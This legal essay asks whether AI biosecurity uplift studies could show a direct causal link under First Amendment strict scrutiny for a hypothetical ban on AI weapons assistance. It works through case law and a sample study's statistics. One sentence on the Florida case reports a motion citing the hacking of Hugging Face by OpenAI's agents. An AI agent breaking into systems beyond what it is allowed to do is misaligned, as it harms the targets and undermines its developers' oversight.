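# AI biosecurity uplift studies as evidence of direct causation under strict scrutiny

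## What uplift studies are and why a court might be asked to rely on them

An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model improves people's performance on a task. In biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent the misuse of biology, participants answer laboratory questions, write a plan, or carry out a harmless procedure at a bench as a stand-in for some step toward a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the tools they would have had anyway, usually the internet.

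AI developers run such studies to decide what safeguards a new model needs. A US court might be asked to rely on one if a legislature forbade AI models to explain how to make these weapons and a developer or user challenged the law as censorship. The government's lawyers might then have to prove that the forbidden explanations contribute to harm, and an uplift study is the closest thing they have to a direct measurement of that contribution.

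The models in question are large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) describes them as mathematical functions that predict what words follow a given input. Software splits the user's question into fragments of words called tokens. The model then computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is long enough. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights, which developers adjust by training the model on an enormous body of writing. A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or put a filter in front of it. But nobody writes the answers in advance, and this matters a good deal to the legal argument.

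The worry about biological weapons comes partly from the AI companies themselves. In June 2026, the heads of several signed a letter to Congress. According to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, the signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode", and noted that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on highly technical laboratory questions. They also called the evidence "genuinely mixed". They asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, and for recordkeeping so that investigators can trace suspicious ones. A lawyer challenging a speech restriction would point out that neither measure limits what a model may tell anyone.

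### A two-arm study in round numbers

In a hypothetical uplift study, researchers recruit 200 volunteers with no laboratory training and choose a proxy task, a safe exercise that requires some of the same skills as the dangerous work. They randomly assign 100 volunteers to use the internet and the AI model, and the other 100, the control arm, to use the internet alone. Everyone gets the same instructions and the same number of days, and the graders do not know who had the model. Thirty people in the model arm succeed, compared with 20 in the control arm.

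The uplift is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is one success rate divided by the other, is 1.5. Both figures describe the same result, but "50% more likely to succeed" sounds much more alarming than "one extra success for every ten people". Opposing lawyers will probably each use the figure that helps their case.

Without the control arm, a reader would see 30 successes and might credit the model with all of them, when about 20 of those people would have succeeded with a search engine. Red-team exercises that have no control group share this problem, because they show what a model supplies but not how much it improves on other sources. Without the lottery, the volunteers who chose the model might be keener or more skilled than the rest, and the gap in results would then reflect the people instead of the software. Random assignment evens out such differences, except for those that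 arise by chance.

Chance affects these results more than most readers expect. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval around that 10-point gap runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the data are consistent with a model that has no effect and with one that doubles the success rate. A statistician would call this a null result because the difference is not statistically significant. With 1,000 people per arm and the same success rates, the interval would have run from about 6 to 14 points, and the gap would have counted as a clear effect.

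Even a clear effect shows only how this model changed these volunteers' performance on the proxy task. Linking that effect to an actual attack requires further evidence.

### When strict scrutiny applies

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", but judges have never read those words as a ban on every law that touches speech. They apply tests of different severity. Strict scrutiny is the most severe, and laws rarely survive it. The government must prove that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests" (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). This means that the law's aim must be of the highest importance and that the law must restrict no more speech than the aim requires.

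Strict scrutiny applies to a law that restricts protected speech because of its content. A law against detailed help with bioweapons depends on content, because an official can tell whether a developer broke it only by reading the model's answer and judging what a reader could learn from it. A noise ordinance, by contrast, applies to a loudspeaker whatever it is playing. If the model's answer is protected speech, strict scrutiny follows almost automatically. The government would then have to show an actual problem and a direct causal link between the speech and the harm, as the Supreme Court required of California in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games.

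Laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content face an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, retells the standard example of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government was punishing him for destroying the card, not for his opinion of the war. To pass intermediate scrutiny, a law must serve an important or substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may restrict speech only incidentally and no more than that interest requires.

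Evidence still matters when a court applies intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. Atkinson and colleagues point out that courts applying it have required the government to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation will relieve them "in a direct and material way". A state may therefore still want an uplift study, though it can rely on a weaker one than it would need under strict scrutiny.

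### Is AI output speech?

All of this assumes that a chatbot's answer is protected speech in the first place, and scholars disagree sharply about that.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) makes the fullest case against First Amendment protection for AI outputs. He argues that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer did not write the answer, could not have predicted it and may well disagree with it, so the answer is no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents'. Nor is it the user's speech, since users ask in order to get something they did not already have in mind. A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the humans in it, so a corporation's ownership of the model does not make the output protected speech. Atkinson and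 colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that a model intends nothing and that without intent there is no speech to protect.

Salib concedes that he is arguing against what he calls an emerging scholarly consensus. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom makes one of the more forceful cases for the opposing view in *AI + 1A* (2026). He starts with the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because readers had a right to receive it. Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control, making expressive choices when they select training data and shape guardrails, much as a newspaper editor does. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, likewise concludes that many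 chatbot outputs are protected.

The two camps disagree most directly about the listener's rights. Salib accepts that people have some First Amendment interest in hearing an unprotected speaker, but he thinks a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest is enough to override it. That wording echoes *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Court let the government keep a Belgian Marxist out of the country although American academics wanted to hear him. Judges defer to the government far more than usual on immigration, so *Kleindienst* seems weak support for a rule about domestic software. *Lamont* seems a closer precedent. Mark and Scher (2025), who take a middle position in *Governing AI R&D*, also treat the listener's right as perhaps the most compelling argument for protection. They think the First Amendment likely covers text that people use a model to create, but likely not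 the weights or the model considered as a speaker in its own right.

Bioweapon instructions are a much less sympathetic case than propaganda, though, and some writers who favor First Amendment protection for AI acknowledge this about criminal instructions generally. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) defends the models themselves, which he regards as curated compilations of human speech. He describes the status of outputs as a mostly theoretical question, and he grants that laws against AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs or for murder-for-hire "would have doctrinal support". Federal appeals courts have allowed punishment for distributing such instructions, but they have also protected dangerous information. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites *Winter v.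 G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable after an error in a mushroom guide left two readers needing liver transplants.

Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein offer the government another argument in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argue that even if outputs are expressive, help with mass-casualty weapons would almost certainly fall into a category of speech that the Supreme Court already allows governments to restrict, such as speech integral to criminal conduct. The government therefore has several ways to avoid strict scrutiny, but its lawyers would be reckless to count on any of them.

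Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words but declined, at that early stage, to hold that the words were protected speech. The case then settled. The question was still in dispute in October 2026, in a federal suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that a victim's widow was urging the court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

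### Disclosure laws and the example statute

The state laws now in place for the most powerful models mostly compel developers to speak and do not restrict what a model may say. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risk, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

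Compelled disclosure can get a much more lenient test, named after the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision. Roughly, the required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to a substantial government interest. Neither developers nor states can be sure whether a court will apply this test or a stricter one. When xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law, but he applied a form of intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, which has already used strict scrutiny to block a law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold also note that courts have struck down mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. Mixed uplift results could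 plausibly create the same problem for a state that ordered developers to announce that their models help people build weapons.

Laws that limit what a model says are beginning to appear. FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* criticizes SB 1119, which restricts what companion chatbots may say to minors and whose main requirements take effect in July 2027. Although SB 1119 doesn't concern weapons, a challenge to it could decide whether AI output is speech before any weapons law reaches a judge. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closest to being a weapons law. It would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, such as enabling mass-casualty biological weapons, or to take precautions against misuse.

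A simpler, invented law makes the problem of proof easier to see. Call it the example statute:

> No developer may make a general-purpose AI model available to the public if the model gives users detailed assistance in making a biological or chemical agent on the official list.

The law places the duty on the developer, not on the person asking. It applies whatever the user's purpose and requires no bad intent from anyone, so it covers answers to a vaccine researcher or a novelist as much as answers to a terrorist. It covers only general-purpose models, not specialized scientific software.

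That last feature distinguishes the example statute from an existing federal crime. 18 U.S.C. 842(p) prohibits teaching or demonstrating how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information on the subject, if the speaker intends this to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular recipient plans to use it for one. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of strangers will almost never have such intent or knowledge. Supporters of the example statute would say that it fills this gap. Opponents would answer that Congress has already shown how to punish dangerous teaching without restricting other people's speech, and that the government must explain why the narrower law is not enough.

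### No test case yet

As of mid-November 2026, no court appears to have weighed an uplift study offered in defense of a restriction on speech, though trial-court filings are hard to search completely and one may have been filed as an exhibit. One tracker that FIRE cites lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, but those cases mostly concern harm that people say they have already suffered.

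The closest thing to a test so far is a Florida case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, accuses OpenAI of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. On September 28, the state asked the court to bar OpenAI temporarily from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) describes a 39-page motion that draws on executives' own statements, a departing researcher's warning, and the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The article mentions no uplift study. On November 12, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development. Either case could bring biosecurity evidence before a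 judge, but in both the plaintiffs seek an order against companies, and no legislature is defending a statute.

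## What the government must prove, and how certain the proof must be

Suppose a developer sues to block the example statute, the invented ban on AI models that give detailed help with biological or chemical weapons. The judge decides that the model's answers are protected speech, so strict scrutiny applies. The state then carries most of the burden of proof. It must show that its interest is compelling and that an actual problem threatens it. It must also prove that the forbidden answers contribute to the problem, that forbidding them would reduce it, and that no law that restricts speech less would work about as well.

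Judges often group several of these steps under "narrow tailoring". Keeping them separate helps because an uplift study is good evidence for some steps and nearly useless for others.

### The interest and the actual problem

The state will almost certainly establish a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a Supreme Court challenge to a counterterrorism law, even the challengers agreed that fighting terrorism was an objective of the highest order. A sensible developer would concede the same about preventing biological attacks, then argue that the importance of preventing an attack is not evidence that chatbots make one more likely.

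The Supreme Court applied the actual-problem rule in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, said that a state must identify an "actual problem" in need of solving, and that restricting speech must be "actually necessary to the solution". The Court found that California had shown neither.

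Scalia took the phrase from *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), and that opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) shows what the rule requires in practice. Cable companies scrambled their adult channels so that only subscribers could watch them, but pictures or sound sometimes leaked through to other homes, a problem known as signal bleed. Congress required operators either to scramble these channels completely or to show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most operators chose the second, so homes with and without children lost access to lawful programming for two-thirds of the day.

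The trial court accepted that the government's interests were compelling, but the government lost, in part because it had "little hard evidence" of how widespread or serious signal bleed was. It could not say how likely a child was to see a recognizable image, how long such images lasted or how clear they were. Its trial evidence was anecdotal and came from a few people, including two city councillors and 18 others. The parties also gave the justices videotapes, some showing explicit images and others static, but nobody explained how typical any of them was.

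A state defending the example statute could easily make the same mistake by filing transcripts in which a model gives alarming answers. The transcripts would have roughly the same limits as the videotapes. They would show that such answers occur, but not how often, whether they are accurate, or whether a reader could act on them. Warnings from the heads of AI companies are somewhat better evidence, since executives usually have little reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own products to Congress, but they are still opinions. An uplift study at least measures what people can do with a model's help and compares it with what they could do already.

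The state also has to specify which problem it is addressing. If the problem is attacks that people have committed with a chatbot's help, the state must identify such an attack. If the problem is an increased risk of such attacks, the state doesn't need a past attack, but it must persuade the judge that the rule covers risks. Most of the argument on that question concerns what the justices have said about causation and deference to legislatures.

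### Two causal links

The Supreme Court used the phrase "a direct causal link" in two cases, a year apart, to describe two different things, though lawyers often cite it as though it were a single requirement.

In *Brown*, the causal link at issue was between the speech and the harm. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent video games and harm to minors, and the Supreme Court treated that admission as nearly decisive.

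In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court considered the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military awards. Xavier Alvarez had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion required a direct causal link "between the restriction imposed and the injury to be prevented", so the government had to show that restricting the speech would help prevent the harm. The government had no evidence that false claims like Alvarez's diluted the public's respect for military awards, and it could not explain why the ridicule he had received online and in the press was not a sufficient remedy.

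Proof that detailed answers from AI models help people make weapons would not by itself show that the example statute would prevent much harm. The law would have little effect if a would-be attacker could get the same answers from an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run at home without the developer's filters. Copies downloaded before the law took effect would go on working.

An uplift study bears mainly on part of the first link. Random assignment gives good reason to believe that the model caused the difference in performance between the two groups, which is stronger evidence of causation than the correlational studies in *Brown* provided. But the study measures what people can do, and harm also requires someone who wants to attack, tries to, and succeeds at every step the study left out.

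On the second link, a study whose control group has only the internet tends to overstate what the example statute would achieve, because the statute would not remove all help from AI models. People would still have the internet, models that refuse some questions, and whatever noncompliant models they could find.

A state would probably still have to prove the second link, even though Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez* was a plurality. The summary in U.S. Courts' *Holding* lists only three justices as joining him, one short of a majority, though others agreed that the Stolen Valor Act was unconstitutional. Five justices in *Brown* had already said that a restriction on speech must be necessary to the solution, and a restriction that prevents no harm isn't necessary.

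### The risk of uncertainty

Under strict scrutiny, the government loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The Supreme Court explained in *Brown* that because California "bears the risk of uncertainty", ambiguous proof would not suffice.

*Playboy* is the clearest example. A separate provision already let any household ask its cable company to block a channel completely, free of charge, but fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked. Blocking might not work well, customers might not have known about it, or signal bleed might not have bothered many people. The government could win only if the reason was that blocking did not work well. The trial court found that the record fit this explanation and customer indifference equally well, and it could not tell whether customers had received enough notice. Kennedy called the case "at best a draw" and wrote that "the tie goes to free expression".

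Many uplift results would leave a judge in much the same position. The hypothetical study of 200 volunteers, for example, produced data compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the success rate. A judge could strike down the example statute on that evidence without finding the model harmless, because the developer wins if the state fails to prove that the model is harmful.

Disagreement among experts hurts the state for the same reason, even if the experts on its side turn out to be right. In *Brown*, Justice Stephen Breyer collected the competing research on video games and would have upheld the law, but he admitted in his dissent that he could not say whether the studies on his side were correct. Justice Samuel Alito, who voted against California on narrower grounds, was not "sure" whether games differed from other media in ways that mattered. Scalia, writing for the majority, responded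 to both in footnotes, reasoning that if a justice was unsure, the state had not carried its burden. A developer's lawyer will quote the AI companies' own letter to Congress, in which they called the evidence "genuinely mixed".

The required degree of certainty is much less clear. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court faulted California's studies for failing to show "the degree of certitude that strict scrutiny requires", but it did not specify that degree. Kennedy's remark about ties suggests that the state must at least show that its causal claim is more likely than not. *Brown* seems to require more than that, though clearly less than certainty. This vagueness gives a trial judge considerable discretion, and a lawyer should be suspicious of anyone who states the standard as a percentage.

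California tried to avoid this burden by arguing that its legislature could make a predictive judgment, from conflicting psychological studies, that violent games would harm children. It relied on *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), a case about federal rules requiring cable systems to carry local broadcast stations, in which the Court said that judges owe substantial deference to Congress's forecasts. The Court repeated this reasoning in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), noting that legislators must often anticipate events for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable".

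Scalia refused to extend *Turner* that far. The Court had judged the cable rules under intermediate scrutiny because they did not depend on the content of speech. California was restricting speech because of its content, so its burden was "much higher". The reason, as Kennedy had explained in *Playboy*, is that judges who give the government the benefit of the doubt when it restricts speech risk leaving in place laws meant to silence dissent or shape people's personalities.

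The state could fairly reply that nobody forms a personality or dissents by reading a laboratory protocol, so the fear behind the rule hardly applies to weapons instructions. This is a good argument for treating such instructions as unprotected speech. It is less useful once a judge has held that they are protected, because the burden in *Brown* is the same even when the speech is worthless. Scalia said in that case that crude video games have as much protection as *The Divine Comedy*.

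For the example statute, a legislative finding therefore carries little weight on its own. The legislature could write into the preamble that AI models materially increase the risk of biological attack, but a judge applying *Brown* would ask whether that was true, not just whether it was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, which is the test under intermediate scrutiny.

### Whether a narrower law would do

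The state must also prove that alternatives that restrict less speech would not work. In *Playboy*, the government had to prove that household blocking would fail. The low number of requests for blocking was not enough proof, because a properly advertised scheme might have worked.

A developer challenging the example statute could propose several alternatives. One is the existing federal crime of teaching weapon-making, which requires intent or knowledge. A state could also require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, or let developers give detailed answers to verified researchers only. Uplift studies provide little evidence about any of these alternatives. For example, a study showing that a model helps novices in the lab does not show whether order screening would have stopped them before they got there.

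The state can at least dismiss counterspeech, the alternative that defeated the Stolen Valor Act. Justice Kennedy thought public ridicule could deal with Alvarez's lies, because a lie does harm by being believed and other people can contradict it. Counterspeech can't prevent the harm from correct instructions for growing a pathogen, because they work regardless of what anyone says about them.

A law's exemptions can also count against it. California restricted video games but not cartoons, although the psychologist whose research it relied on had found similar effects from both, and the Supreme Court called the law "wildly underinclusive". The example statute covers general-purpose AI models but not textbooks, search engines or specialized biological software, so a developer would argue that the same information remains available elsewhere. The state could answer that argument with an uplift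 study that has an internet control arm. If people with the model clearly outperform people who have the whole internet, the model does something that the exempt sources do not, and the state has a principled reason to single it out. California had no such evidence about video games. The state would still need a separate comparison to justify exempting specialized software.

Small effects are a further difficulty for the state. The video game industry already had a voluntary rating system, but Breyer pointed out in his dissent that about 20% of those under 17 could still buy games rated M, for players aged 17 and older. He thought this gap justified the law. Scalia answered that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". A developer would quote this against any study showing uplift of a few points. The state should answer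 that Scalia was discussing points of compliance with a store policy, while the study measures points of success on a task related to mass killing. That answer is partly persuasive, but it commits the state to explaining how much actual danger a point on a proxy task represents.

### Deference on terrorism and foreign adversaries

The government's best reply is that the Supreme Court has sometimes accepted far weaker proof of causation in terrorism cases.

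*Humanitarian Law Project* concerned a federal ban on giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign organizations the government had designated as terrorist. An American human-rights group wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish militant organization fighting Turkey, how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. The Court held, six to three, that Congress could forbid even this training.

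The decision is useful to the government because the Court applied what Chief Justice John Roberts called a more demanding standard, though he did not use the words "strict scrutiny". The Court chose that standard because it rejected the argument that the law regulated only conduct. Whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said, since the law banned teaching a "specific skill" but allowed passing on general knowledge. The example statute draws nearly the same line by forbidding "detailed assistance".

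He then accepted a causal chain that nobody had measured. Training might free up resources for violence, lend the group legitimacy that helped it recruit, or teach it to use peace talks to buy time to rearm. The evidence consisted mainly of a congressional finding, a State Department official's affidavit and the groups' violent histories. Breyer, in dissent, wanted specific facts showing that such teaching would lead to attacks. The majority called that demand "dangerous" and said that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". A competent uplift study would exceed this standard.

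In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to the US market. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law. The government feared, among other things, that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app. It conceded that it had no specific intelligence of this happening in the United States. It relied instead on what ByteDance had done in other countries, and the judges thought this was enough. On the related fear that China would collect Americans' data, they wrote that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize".

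The law professor Eric Goldman objected in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway* that accepting inferences about "conjectural risks" did not sound like the rigorous review that strict scrutiny is supposed to involve. He has a point, because the ruling is difficult to reconcile with *Brown* unless national security is different, which is more or less what the judges said.

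The Supreme Court affirmed the result a month later under a less demanding test. It found the law content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny, and relied only on the data-collection concern. It deferred to the government's prediction even though China may not yet have used TikTok to obtain Americans' data. The Court neither approved nor rejected the appeals court's strict scrutiny analysis, which remains the most helpful ruling for the government.

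Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion would interest a state worried about open-weight models. He conceded that he did not know whether the law would achieve its ends, since a determined adversary might simply replace one surveillance app with another, but he voted to uphold it because the problem appeared real and the response seemed appropriate. That is considerably easier to show than the link *Alvarez* requires between a restriction and the injury it prevents. But Gorsuch wrote only for himself, after what he described as a fortnight's work, and he called his observations tentative.

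### Could a state borrow that deference?

A state legislature would probably receive little of the deference the Court showed in *Humanitarian Law Project*. Roberts deferred mainly because judges do not receive intelligence briefings and because the case involved foreign relations, which the Constitution largely entrusts to Congress and the President. State legislatures do not receive such briefings or conduct foreign relations. If California passed the example statute, it would be in much the same position in court as it was in *Brown*.

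A state's lawyers could answer that good information about weapons programs is equally hard for any legislature to get, and that they can put federal agencies' assessments into the record. This might help a little, but the judge may then ask why Congress, which has those assessments and more, has not passed the law itself and has relied instead on a crime that requires intent or knowledge.

Congress would be in a stronger position if it passed the example statute, but it would still face the limits that Roberts set. The material-support law covered only speech to, under the direction of, or in coordination with groups the speaker knew to be terrorist, and a chatbot that answers a stranger's question is not coordinating with anyone. The Supreme Court said it was "in no way" suggesting that the government could regulate independent speech, even with proof that the speech benefited foreign terrorists.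 It also declined to suggest that Congress could extend the ban to support for domestic organizations.

The government could argue that by "independent speech" Roberts meant advocacy. That is a fair reading, since much of the opinion contrasts coordinated help with independent advocacy for a cause, and a recipe for a toxin is not advocacy. But the lawful teaching in *Humanitarian Law Project* became dangerous because of who the pupils were, and the teachers knew who they were. The example statute deliberately doesn't require such knowledge. This lets it reach a company with millions of anonymous users, but it also puts the statute outside the precedent its defenders would most like to cite.

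*TikTok* is even weaker support. ByteDance could comply with the law by selling the platform, and every video could stay up unchanged. The example statute targets what the model says, so a sale would not satisfy it. The justices also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a distinct inquiry. Congress might get closer to the precedent by restricting only models that a foreign adversary controls, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could still answer the same questions, so the law would do little about biological weapons.

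Even a legislature that gets no deference can learn from these cases to investigate alternatives before imposing a ban. The D.C. Circuit called its decision "fact-bound" and gave great weight to the years officials had spent investigating TikTok. They had held dozens of meetings and gone through scores of drafts of a possible compromise before concluding that nothing short of a sale would work. A state that had first tried order screening, or restricted access for unverified users, and documented the results could defend its rejection of alternatives much better than one that had gone straight to a ban. It should also do this work in public, because the justices decided *TikTok* without looking at the classified evidence the government had filed.

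### Can a raised risk be the actual problem?

The example statute probably stands or falls on this question. No Supreme Court decision settles it, and both sides have respectable arguments.

One argument for counting increased risk is that ordinary law already does so. Legislatures punish drunk driving without waiting for a crash, because the driver has already done wrong by making one more likely. The Supreme Court likewise described the material-support law as a preventive measure against "aid that makes the attacks more likely to occur". This argument is stronger when the harm is catastrophic and irreversible. If only an attack can establish an actual problem, the state cannot act until thousands of people are dead, and it is hard to believe that the First Amendment requires this.

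Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a biological attack killing 100,000 people is one in 1,000 each year, and that AI models raise it to 1.5 in 1,000. The models then add 50 expected deaths a year. A legislature would readily regulate a car part that killed 50 people a year.

But a judge should be wary of this calculation. If the starting chance is one in a million instead, the same 50% increase adds one expected death every 20 years. No uplift study measures the starting chance, and a 50% improvement on a proxy task does not mean a 50% increase in attacks. The state could therefore produce almost any figure by choosing its assumptions, and a large enough imagined catastrophe would justify restricting almost any speech, including chemistry textbooks and published papers on viruses.

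Opponents can also cite *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, in which the Supreme Court refused to let the government ban speech by weighing its value against its social costs. The Court refused again in *Brown*. *Stevens* concerned the creation of new categories of unprotected speech, so it does not directly govern what counts as a problem under strict scrutiny. Still, a court that rejected this balancing in *Stevens* is unlikely to accept it as part of strict scrutiny.

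The better view seems to be that a raised risk can count if the state proves the rise. Opponents tend to confuse uncertainty about whether the risk has risen with uncertainty about whether an attack will happen. Someone who rolls a die hundreds of times can prove that it is loaded without being able to predict the next roll. In the same way, a state might prove that access to a model makes dangerous work easier, and that this raises the chance of an attack, without knowing whether or when an attack will come. *Brown* does not forbid a state to act on a well-established risk whose outcome is unknown, only to act when nobody can tell whether the risk has risen, which was California's position on video games.

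*Playboy* fits this reading. The government had said that millions of children were at risk of seeing explicit images. Kennedy objected that it had avoided "articulating the true nature and extent of the risk", not that a risk cannot count as a harm. The state defending the example statute would have to say which people the models help, with which steps, by roughly how much compared with the internet, and why those steps are the ones that have kept attackers from succeeding. A clear result from a well-designed uplift study would answer much of this, but it would not show that those steps are what has kept attackers from succeeding. If the state left that point uncertain, the judge could not, under *Brown*, resolve the uncertainty in its favor.

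## How judges have tested studies offered to justify limits on speech

No judge appears to have decided whether an uplift study proves a direct causal link, but judges have examined research on violent video games, therapy for teenagers and social media that governments offered to prove such a link. The judges' objections were similar enough across cases that a lawyer can predict most of what an opponent would say about an uplift study.

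### The experiments behind California's video game law

In *Brown*, California relied mainly on Craig Anderson, a psychologist known for his work on media violence. For example, *Video Games and Aggressive Thoughts, Feelings, and Behavior in the Laboratory and in Life*, which he published with Karen Dill in 2000, describes two studies. In the first, college students who reported playing more violent games also reported behaving more aggressively.

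In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned students to play either a violent shooting game or a nonviolent puzzle game. Each student then played a reaction-time contest against an imaginary opponent, in which the winner of a round could punish the loser with a blast of noise. After losing a round, students who had played the shooting game gave slightly longer blasts.

The questionnaire could not show whether violent games make students aggressive or aggressive students choose violent games. The second study used random assignment, which largely solves that problem, so it is real evidence of causation, but the effect it measured was a longer noise in a laboratory.

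Quoting the appeals court, Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that nearly all of this research showed correlation, not causation, and that most of the studies had "significant, admitted flaws in methodology". He also thought the effects were tiny, such as children feeling more aggressive or making louder noises for a few minutes after a violent game. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore", and Scalia wrote that preventing this is not a compelling state interest.

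Scalia also noted that Anderson, testifying in a similar lawsuit, had said that violent games and violent television had effects of about the same size. Anderson had also acknowledged that researchers found the same effects when children played Sonic the Hedgehog, a game rated suitable for everyone, or looked at a picture of a gun. California did not restrict violent television, games rated for everyone or pictures of guns, and the majority thought this mismatch was enough on its own to defeat the law.

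A randomized trial probably would not have saved California's law in *Brown*, though lawyers sometimes describe the case as a ruling against correlational studies. Scalia wrote that "nearly all" of the research was correlational, but some of the research he ridiculed came from experiments. He also wrote that proof that violent games cause minors to act aggressively "would at least be a beginning", so he evidently expected the state to prove something more, which random assignment would not have supplied.

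### What Breyer and Alito made of the same research

Justice Breyer thought California had good evidence of causation. In his dissent, he cited longitudinal studies, which followed the same children over time and found that those who played more violent games became more aggressive. He also cited randomized experiments, school surveys, brain imaging, and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. In one 2010 meta-analysis, Anderson and his colleagues called violent games "a causal risk factor for long-term harmful outcomes". Other researchers found that playing a violent game had a greater effect than watching one, which is hard to reconcile with the testimony Scalia quoted.

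Breyer reasoned that games are excellent teachers because they let a player practice a task, form habits and collect rewards, and he noted that the armed forces use them for training. An uplift study tests a similar idea more directly by measuring whether people with the model can do something that people without it cannot.

Breyer could not say which researchers were right, so he relied on professional bodies that had reviewed the studies. Six medical and psychological associations said in 2000 that more than 1,000 studies pointed "overwhelmingly" to a causal connection between media violence and aggression in some children. He would then have deferred to the legislature. With help from the Supreme Court's library, he also listed the peer-reviewed articles on each side in two appendixes.

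Scalia objected that most of this research was outside the record of evidence the parties had submitted. Another weakness of the list is that counting articles gives a careful experiment and a poor survey the same weight. Still, Breyer described the research more fully than Scalia did, and he was right that it included experiments.

He also applied strict scrutiny more flexibly, weighing the law's harm to speech against its benefits. He considered California's restriction modest because a child could still get any game with a parent's help. The example statute would be a harder case for him because it would restrict what adults can read, including scientists with good reasons to ask, though the harm it aims to prevent is far worse than childhood aggression.

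Justice Alito voted against California because he found the law too vague, but he criticized the majority for being so sure that a new technology was no different from older ones. He thought legislators might be better placed to judge. He also feared that states would now need evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable given the nature of the phenomenon in question". Biosecurity presents much the same problem, since nobody can run a trial in which volunteers try to make a real weapon. However, only Chief Justice Roberts joined Alito's opinion, and a trial judge has to follow the majority.

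### The Indianapolis arcade case

Ten years before *Brown*, a federal appeals court considered Anderson and Dill's two studies. In *American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick*, Judge Richard Posner (2001) reviewed an Indianapolis ordinance that kept unaccompanied minors away from arcade machines with graphic violence. The trial judge had required only a reasonable basis for thinking that the ordinance would protect children, and he found it in the two studies and in wider research on media violence. Posner held that the city's grounds had to be "compelling and not merely plausible", found that the studies did not meet that standard, and ordered the trial judge to block the ordinance.

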